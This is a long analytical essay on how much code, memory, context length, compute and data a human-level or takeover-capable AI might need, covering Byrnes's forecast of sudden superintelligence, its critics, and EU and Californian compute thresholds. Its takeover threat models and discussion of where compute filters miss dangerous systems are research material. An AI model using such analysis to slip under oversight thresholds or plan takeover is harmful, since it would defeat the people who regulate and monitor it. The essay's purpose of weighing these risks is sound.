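In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, estimates how much computing power it would take to run a brain-like AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run it at human speed.

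Byrnes starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. He thinks an average synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second across the brain. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal, so his estimate is at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, compared with the 8.3 × 10¹³ that the graphics card can do.

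One operation per signal is at the bottom of the range of 1 to 100 that the researcher Joe Carlsmith proposed in an earlier report. Byrnes defends it by distinguishing between copying a machine and doing the same job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which is far slower. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz and rough imitations had run on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes thinks that implementing the brain's methods directly would take perhaps 100 times less computation than simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify that number, but he treats it as a safety margin, and his figure of 10¹⁴ doesn't depend on it.

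Byrnes's memory estimate is more surprising, at about 10 GB for the whole cortex. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of thing a language model also knows, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would fit into 100 GB with little loss and knows about 100 times as much of this material as any person. A person's share would therefore take up about 1 GB, and the whole cortex would hold ten times that. Ten gigabytes is roughly 100 billion bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. That is also enough to store 100 bits a second for 25 years, which he thinks is, if anything, too much.

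In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB, or about a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his 75%, but the correction matters more than he suggests. The card has 24 GB of memory, so it could hold 10 GB and read through all of it 100 times a second. With 100 GB, much of the data would have to sit in slower memory elsewhere in the PC. Byrnes expects this to be manageable because most memories are dormant at any moment. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that the brain doesn't check everything it knows with every thought.

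Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware, thinks the estimate is wrong about memory. Graphics cards are fast at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse, so most of the multiplications would be by zero. If the card instead fetches each connection as needed, its memory speed limits how fast the model runs, and Cannell calculates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 of these cards. He accepts that the brain may hold far fewer than 10¹⁴ bytes of real information, but he argues that a compressed network has to do more arithmetic to use the information it stores.

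Byrnes used GPT-3 to test the idea that the brain uses its many synapses to save on arithmetic. If it did, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3. But he estimates that the brain's language areas do about ten times as many operations to think one thought as GPT-3 does to process one token forwards and backwards. Cannell answers that the brain uses its extra synapses to learn from far less data, and that GPT-3 can be small only because it was trained on so much.

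| Estimate for running a human-level system | Operations per second | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Cannell | limited by memory speed | about 100 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | about 1,200 |
| Median on the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | about 3,600 |

The figures differ by a factor of thousands, and Byrnes chose low values at several steps. The difference matters a lot for whether someone could run such a system at home, but less for whether one could exist at all, since a medium-sized company could easily afford even 3,600 gaming cards.

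There is probably a limit to how small a capable system can be. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at practically all thinking, could write a human-level program for a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes, though a strong believer in small programs, doubts it. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, and he suspects the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on 16 MB of knowledge.

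### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden arrival

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) then moves from running such a system to inventing and training it. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, which he describes as roughly 100 million copies of one repeating unit, each with about six layers. The copies all start out more or less random and then learn. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but Byrnes expects someone will eventually find out or hit on something equivalent, probably within 5 to 25 years.

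Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could then train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the arithmetic that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². At the speed he gave for the RTX 4090, that would take more than seven years. He says training on one card might take many months, but that would require a faster card or a method that needs even less arithmetic. He expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

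His most unusual prediction is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built around language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

He thinks language models give a misleading picture of how progress would go. They learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero. Getting AlphaZero from random play to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it superhuman took little further design work. Once researchers had a human-level system, they could run it faster, make it bigger and let thousands of copies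 share what they learned.

If this is right, a small group could produce a system capable of takeover before most people had heard of the method. Byrnes doesn't think the system would need to improve its own code to reach that level, so his forecast differs from Yudkowsky's position in the 2008 debate.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects someone to have an inefficient version of a new method before anyone has an efficient one. Developers with large computing clusters would get useful results from the inefficient version, possibly by combining it with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have used a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. In that case, the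 world would get some warning, and the leading companies would probably be ahead of anyone working in a basement.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. He thinks one could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, yet the models took years of research to reach their present level. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

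Another commenter argued that because evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AGI, and then spend a long time looking for the others. A third commenter countered that people copying a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine gradually, but if someone copies a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until the last piece is in place.

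Byrnes agrees that weak versions would come first, but he thinks they would impress nobody. A half-finished brain-like system would do worse than existing language models, so it would look like another obscure research project until it was nearly complete. He also can't see what would slow progress after that if speed, size and copying are all easy to add.

Byrnes's 0 to 30 person-years is less dramatic than it first sounds, because the count starts only when the new method can do things that language models can't. Decades of work may come before that point, and every improvement in language models moves it later. Greenblatt argues that there could still be a delay after it, because making the method efficient could be slow. If early versions need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, researchers could spend years closing that gap, and they would need big clusters in the meantime.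 He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top data-centre chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. This is a narrower event than the one Byrnes forecasts, as Byrnes allows up to two years.

### Why nobody has found it

Byrnes argues that a simple and immensely valuable method could exist without anyone having found it, even though neuroscience is an old field and companies have spent billions on AI. Simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, he says. People had wheels and suitcases for ages before they put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Nobody has proved it so far, but the proof could still turn out to be short.

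These examples show that a long search doesn't rule out a simple answer, but they don't make one likely. The failures of neuroscience are at least some evidence against one. Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of theories of the cortex and that none has led to a program with any modern practical use.

Some readers think researchers have already found the simple core. One of them argued that the recipe behind language models is remarkably simple, and that Byrnes overlooks it because he expects the brain's to be simpler still. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that match it without clearly beating it. On this reading, the choice of design matters little, and most of the gains come from more data and computing power. The small-program view would then be right that the code is short, but the code would do little without an enormous training run.

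The history of language models since 2020 supports this reader more than Byrnes. Greenblatt adds that people who expected superintelligence from a small group generally didn't predict huge investment in AI beforehand, while people who expected gradual progress did. He treats this as evidence of about two to one against the sudden view, which would lower a 50% estimate only to about 33%. Byrnes answers that the long run of improvements in language models comes from their dependence on data and computing power, so it's a poor guide to a method that needs little of either.

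The falling price of computing supports Byrnes's argument. One commenter estimated in 2025 that training an AI with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Until recently, few people could afford to test a brain-like method at full scale, even if they had thought of one.

### Byrnes in 2026

In early 2026 Byrnes discussed these views again with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira had been using AI agents to write software and found them good enough that he questioned whether a different kind of AI was needed. Byrnes conceded he would have been surprised by how much language models could do. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", since they obviously keep improving at many things.

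Byrnes still thinks language models lack an ability that humans have. If millions of them were sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, he doesn't believe they would build up science and technology from nothing, as humans did. A language model can work with a new idea in its context window, but the window is limited, and he thinks open-ended progress requires a system to keep updating its weights with knowledge it has worked out for itself. Shapira suggested that developers could get around this limit by having the model take notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes doubted that this would go far enough, and said that if it did, the models would become more ruthless as they pursued results instead of imitating people.

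He compared language models to aeroplanes and the future method to rockets. A heat shield for rockets doesn't improve aeroplanes, so people who judge research by whether it improves aeroplanes will ignore the heat shield. He still expects the new method to go from almost unknown to superintelligent within a year or two, or less.

This forecast is hard to test in advance. If the important research looks unimpressive until shortly before the end, a lack of impressive results is consistent with the forecast. Progress in language models could weaken it, though, because if they learn to build up new knowledge over months or years, there will be less reason to expect a separate breakthrough. Byrnes wasn't sure that takeover would require the ability he thinks they lack.

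### Why short code can still be hard to find

A program can be very short and still be nearly impossible to find by guessing. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different strings of that length. Researchers don't guess at random, and they have working brains to study. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, and Karpathy could write microgpt in 200 lines only because other people had spent decades working out what to write. So we can't tell from the length of the genome when someone will write a small dangerous program, or whether anyone ever will.

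A short program can still produce a large finished system. Byrnes puts what a human-level mind has learned at between 10 and 100 GB, about 13 to 130 times the size of the whole genome. This range is well below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 865 GB, but still equivalent to thousands of books.

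## What code volume, context length and computing power reveal about danger

Some people think both sides of this argument are looking at the wrong quantities. They accept that there may be a danger threshold, but they don't expect to find it by counting lines of code, tokens or arithmetic operations, because none of these measures what a system can do.

A quantity can also grow smoothly and still have a sudden effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares, gives nuclear fission as an example. Adding a little uranium to a lump can raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from 0.99 to 1.01. After 1,000 generations, a group of 1,000 neutrons will have practically disappeared at the lower rate but grown to about 21 million at the higher one.

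Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in the chimpanzee comparison that Yudkowsky used against Hanson. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger. Language models have grown far more, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 (2019) to an unofficially estimated total of about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 (2023). Since nobody knows which change in the human brain mattered, they think nobody can look at a current AI and tell how close it is to a similar jump in ability.

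Their argument doesn't show that the threshold is close. Physicists can calculate how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction because they know what happens to the neutrons, but no comparable theory connects an AI's size to its abilities. Brain size isn't a reliable guide to an animal's abilities either, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours.

A count of code, context length or computing power could locate the danger threshold only if it were closely related to ability. A high count doesn't show that a system is dangerous if equally large systems differ greatly in ability, and if equally able systems differ greatly in size, a low count doesn't show that a system is safe. The second problem matters more for the claim that takeover requires a huge amount of information, because that claim is about the smallest system that could take over.

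### Lines of code

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's email, chat apps and files so it can act as an assistant. OSS Insight (2026) reports that it has more than 270,000 lines of code, while *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a software developer's blog post, gives about half a million. A rival, NanoClaw, does a similar job with roughly 500 lines of core logic, according to VentureBeat.

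The comparison understates how much code NanoClaw ends up using, because OpenClaw comes with the code for each chat app built in, whereas NanoClaw has the language model add that code when a user wants it. Another small rival, nanobot, is advertised as 99% smaller than OpenClaw. OSS Insight points out that this figure counts only nanobot's 5,551-line core, and that the full program has about 30,000 lines, which makes it 89% smaller. Even so, programs of this kind can differ in length by a factor of nine or more.

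OpenLAIR Research's *Nano-Claw-Code* describes a more controlled comparison. The developers took a version of the coding tool Claude Code with about 405,500 lines, removed the features they considered unnecessary, and rewrote the rest in about 5,800 lines. They gave both programs the same Claude model and the same 40 programming tasks, and each solved 22. This is weak evidence, since 40 tasks are few and the developers ran the test themselves. But the result isn't surprising, because both programs relied on the same model weights for most of the difficult work.

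Far more data exists for the opposite comparison, which keeps the code the same and changes the weights. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that a model has to fix by editing the code. In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent had scored 65% with 100 lines of Python. (The 100 lines cover the agent itself, and PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page mentions "a bit more" for the parts around it.) Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results for more than 80 models in this scaffold. The weakest, Command A, solved 7.8% of the problems, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, solved 97%.

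A short scaffold doesn't imply a weak system. On this benchmark, both models scored lower in their developers' larger scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex.

A program can also get longer without doing anything new. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and that the Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July. The Rust version passed the same test suite, with over a million individual checks, so the extra lines reflect the change of language much more than any new ability.

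Bun also shows that writing a lot of code is no longer much of an obstacle. At its peak Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and the job would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Even if a dangerous AI would need a million lines of new code, that requirement is probably no longer a reliable safeguard.

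Still, Claude was translating a program that already worked, and the tests showed where it had gone wrong. Nobody planning a takeover would have a working example to copy or a million checks to run. Sumner also spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. The new version had 19 known bugs that the old one didn't, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he isn't a neutral judge.

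In ordinary software development, more code has meant only slightly more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

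| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The economists think this is because people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which is low enough that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people's time. The data cover mostly public projects, so the results could differ for private company software.

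These results are a good reason not to measure ability by lines of code. They are weak evidence that an AI acting against people would be slow, because it wouldn't wait for a person to approve its code. It would still have to find its own mistakes, and unchecked AI-written code often contains some.

A very small program can do serious damage. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer in January 2003, sent itself in packets of 376 bytes, according to CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic. That is less than an eight-hundredth of the size of nanochat's code. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and disrupted banks, transport and government offices, Paxson, Savage and colleagues report. But it couldn't plan or adapt, so it was nowhere near capable of takeover.

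### How much a model can use at once

The advertised length of a model's context window is a poor guide to its ability, although a system that plans something complicated does have to keep track of many facts. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a window of 10 million tokens, ten times as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. It was also 50 times as long as the 200,000-token window of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Yet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Scout scored about 57% and Claude about 68% without extra thinking time, according to their developers.

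A model may also use a long context window badly. In early tests, a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long document, which it could do by matching words from the question. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) designed *NoLiMa* to prevent this. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the sentence and the question share no useful words.

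Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the advertised length or less, 11 of the 13 scored less than half as well as they had on the short texts. Even the score of GPT-4o, one of the best models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

These models are now old. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent results, but only for two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the same two models lost only about 15 points between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. How much of its context window a model can use therefore depends heavily on the task.

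Long inputs cause difficulties besides finding the right sentence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler text between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and coding problems. In a separate test, they asked each model to repeat the facts and the question word for word, to check whether a model that answered wrongly had been able to find what it needed.

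Language models often perform worse on long inputs even when they can retrieve the relevant information. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. In one simple task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. Its accuracy dropped by 59% from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its ability to recite the values dropped by only 8%.

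Du and colleagues then replaced the filler with blank spaces, which shouldn't distract the model, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, which left only the greater distance between the facts and the question. The losses ranged from 13.9% to 85% across the five models and various tasks.

The strongest closed models in the study mostly lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on the variables task, and Gemini's mathematics score rose slightly. But Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed since. The study does show that a model can have all the relevant facts in its context window and still fail to use them.

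Models sometimes do better with less text. *UNREAL* (2026) compares a model that reads a full set of documents with one that reads only selected passages. On the LOFT benchmark, the model reading selected passages did better at every selection size tested. Passages that looked relevant but weren't did more harm than random ones. Du and colleagues got a smaller gain, up to 4% on another benchmark, by having GPT-4o copy out the relevant facts before answering from the copy.

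### Working beyond the window

A model can work on a task much larger than its context window if its scaffold keeps notes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. At each step, its input included only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes without a set limit and search them later. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, over 800 times that 30,000-token limit.

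Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the only person who tried the task, who worked for five hours. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing. It treated undelivered orders as delivered, concluded that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when it continued to be charged a $2 fee. Every model had at least one run that went wrong in a similar way.

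If forgetting caused these failures, they should have started around the time when the window filled up and old messages dropped out. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the two. Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day in one of its note files and never looked at it again. Five runs per model is too few to rule out a modest effect of memory, but the models' main problem seems to have been poor judgement about what was happening. A larger window wouldn't necessarily have fixed that. (A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026).)

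Besides keeping notes, a model can pass parts of a job to other copies of itself, an arrangement known as recursive calling. Each copy reads its part in its own window and returns a short report. Suppose a window holds 30,000 tokens and each report takes 300. One copy can then read the reports of 100 others, which have read 3 million tokens between them. If each of those copies has 100 helpers of its own, the total is 300 million. (In practice it would be somewhat less, since instructions take up space too.)

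The Bun translation combined both methods. At about ten tokens a line, the original program would be about 5 million tokens, too many for a context window of one million. So Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Up to 64 copies of Claude then used these notes to work on separate files. Other copies, which saw only the proposed changes, looked for mistakes.

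A short context window still causes problems that notes and helpers don't solve. A 300-token report leaves out nearly everything its writer read, and the writer may not know which detail will matter. If two documents contradict each other and different copies read them, the contradiction may not appear in either report. Copies also can't see what the others are doing unless someone arranges it. Two minutes into the first full run of the Bun translation, one copy set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and the copies began to interfere with each other's work, so Sumner had to change their instructions.

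Notes also don't give a model new skills the way training does, which is close to Byrnes's point about updating weights. With a simple scaffold, the context window can be a hard limit. DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, also uses mini-SWE-agent and counts running out of window as a failure, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A short window therefore makes some tasks slower, more expensive or less reliable, but window length alone doesn't determine which tasks a system can do.

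### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, is the one count that governments have written into law. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

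California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing plans for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The thresholds in both laws only determine which developers have extra duties, and are not presented as the point at which takeover becomes possible.

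A rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes about four more. With 49 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

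That is 3% below the European line and about a tenth of the Californian one. The rule of thumb can be off by more than 3%, and it leaves out later training, so V4-Pro may well be over the European line. Its abilities would be the same either way. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, is clearly over the line, although it is much weaker.

### Whether compute is a useful first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Developers can improve a model with cleaner data, by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by giving it tools and more computing time when it runs. Much of this adds little or nothing to the total compute used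 in training.

One of her examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, a model less than a year older with over 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the rule above, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that move as typical training runs grow, combined with other measures of risk.

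In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argued that training compute is a crude proxy for risk but a useful first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. It is easy to measure and fairly hard to disguise, and outsiders can check it to some extent. A compute threshold also exempts the many developers who can't afford a large training run. Heim and Koessler would rely on tests of the models themselves to decide which precautions are necessary.

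Both sides accept that a model below the compute threshold could be dangerous. They differ mainly over how often that will happen and whether the threshold is still worth using as a filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but missing a model capable of takeover could do enormous harm, so even a small share of misses would matter. Heim and Koessler would answer that no other measure is available as early. That is true, but it only justifies using compute alongside later tests of models on both sides of the threshold.

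Since 2024, measuring training compute has become more likely to miss a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. It had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by making the initial training run bigger. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up reasoning training as well.

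Ability per parameter has also risen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) measures it as capability density, which is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to match a given model's test results, divided by the given model's actual number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the best density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a developer a year from now could match today's results with about a tenth of the parameters.

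The compute needed may not fall as fast, since part of the gain comes from training small models on more text, as with Llama 3. Developers may also tune their models to the kinds of tests Xiao and colleagues used. But the programming results from Vals AI show the same pattern on a harder task.

| Model | Parameters | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 70.0% |
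| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 86.0% |
| GPT OSS 120B | about 120 billion | 33.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.4% |

The two Qwen models are the same size, but their scores differ by 16 points. Qwen 3.8 27B also beats Kimi K2 Thinking by almost 26 points with less than a thirtieth of the parameters. It outscores models several times its size on a broader index of tests too, according to the Belgian research centre imec, and it fits on a single data-centre chip. These comparisons probably exaggerate the gain somewhat. The SWE-bench problems are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the solutions. A programming test also hardly measures factual knowledge, on which DeepSeek's smaller V4 model did worse than its larger one.

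Byrnes guessed that training a brain-like system would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 500 times lower than the European threshold and 5,000 times lower than the Californian one. If he is right, both thresholds would miss the system that worried him most, and this would be the most extreme case of such a miss.

### Where size does predict ability

Model size is more informative when other things stay the same. If a developer trains several models by the same method on the same kind of data, the larger ones usually have better average results. This pattern is regular enough that developers use small training runs to forecast the results of big ones. DeepSeek's summer 2026 models fit it, as V4 Pro scored 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's results and the much smaller V4 Flash scored 88.8%. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 was an exception, scoring slightly higher than Qwen 3.8 Max,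 the top model in its series.

This is why compute works reasonably well as a filter at any one time. Leading developers know roughly the same methods, so a developer that spends 100 times as much on training as another will usually have the more capable model. A company can also use this pattern to predict that its next model will be stronger than its current one, and prepare its tests and security before training finishes. Compute predicts capability less well across models from different years or developers, and even less well for untried methods.

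Even within a model family, compute predicts only average performance across many tasks well, while a takeover would depend on whether the system could do the hardest necessary steps. DeepSeek's two models differ by 6 points on problems that would take a person less than 15 minutes and by 10 points on those that would take one to four hours. There are only 42 of the longer problems, so the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. But a forecast of the overall score wouldn't have shown which of those 42 problems either model could solve, and nobody has a curve that relates training compute to the ability to take over.

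## How much data a capable learner needs

The estimate of training compute multiplies weights by training tokens. When people say an AI needs a huge amount of information, they usually mean the tokens. People learn from far fewer words than the trillions used to train recent language models, so the need for trillions may be a weakness of present methods rather than a requirement for every capable learner. Several research groups have tried to close this gap, with mixed success.

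### The Chinchilla rule and the supply of text

In 2020 OpenAI showed that larger language models predict text better, which set off a race to build bigger ones, as Lee recounts on Understanding AI. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers were giving these models far too little text. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss:

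L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Any model would have a loss of at least 1.69, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little text.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a penalty of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, so enlarging it would have helped very little. DeepMind then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the total loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than twice as many weights as Chinchilla.

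The Chinchilla researchers concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights in a model should also double the number of training tokens. Their ratio of 20 tokens per weight became the standard rule. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text.

The rule is now mostly out of use. It gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is over 670 for each of the 49 billion weights it uses to process any one token. If all 1.6 trillion of its weights are counted, the ratio is about 21, close to Chinchilla's.

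Lee cites an old Epoch AI estimate that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available and that developers would reach the limit around 2026. DeepSeek has since trained on about 25 trillion words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch's Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

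*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers spend on the main training run quadruples annually. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text. A developer that followed the rule and started with 33 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion in a little over three years. Using synthetic text or training on the same text several times could postpone a shortage.

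Lee doubts that the shortage will last. He compares a language model to a slow student who has to read thousands of documents to understand a topic, and he expects later models to learn more from each document. The best evidence that this is possible is that people already do it.

### What a person takes in

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. A child who hears 23,000 words a day reaches that total at about age 12. Stored as text, those words would take up around half a gigabyte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from about 250,000 times as many words.

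Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in 2024 that this comparison leaves out visual data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, for a total of more than 1,000 terabytes. In later talks he used 2 megabytes a second, which gives 115 terabytes, slightly less than DeepSeek's 132.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a far smaller number, based on measurements of what people do. It puts human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Over 100 years, 10 bits a second adds up to about 4 GB, even without subtracting time for sleep.

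| What the estimate counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears | Birth to about 12 | 0.5 GB |
| Signals from the eyes, at 2 MB a second | Birth to 4 | 115 TB |
| Signals from the eyes, at 20 MB a second | Birth to 4 | 1,150 TB |
| Information in a person's behaviour | 100 years | 4 GB |

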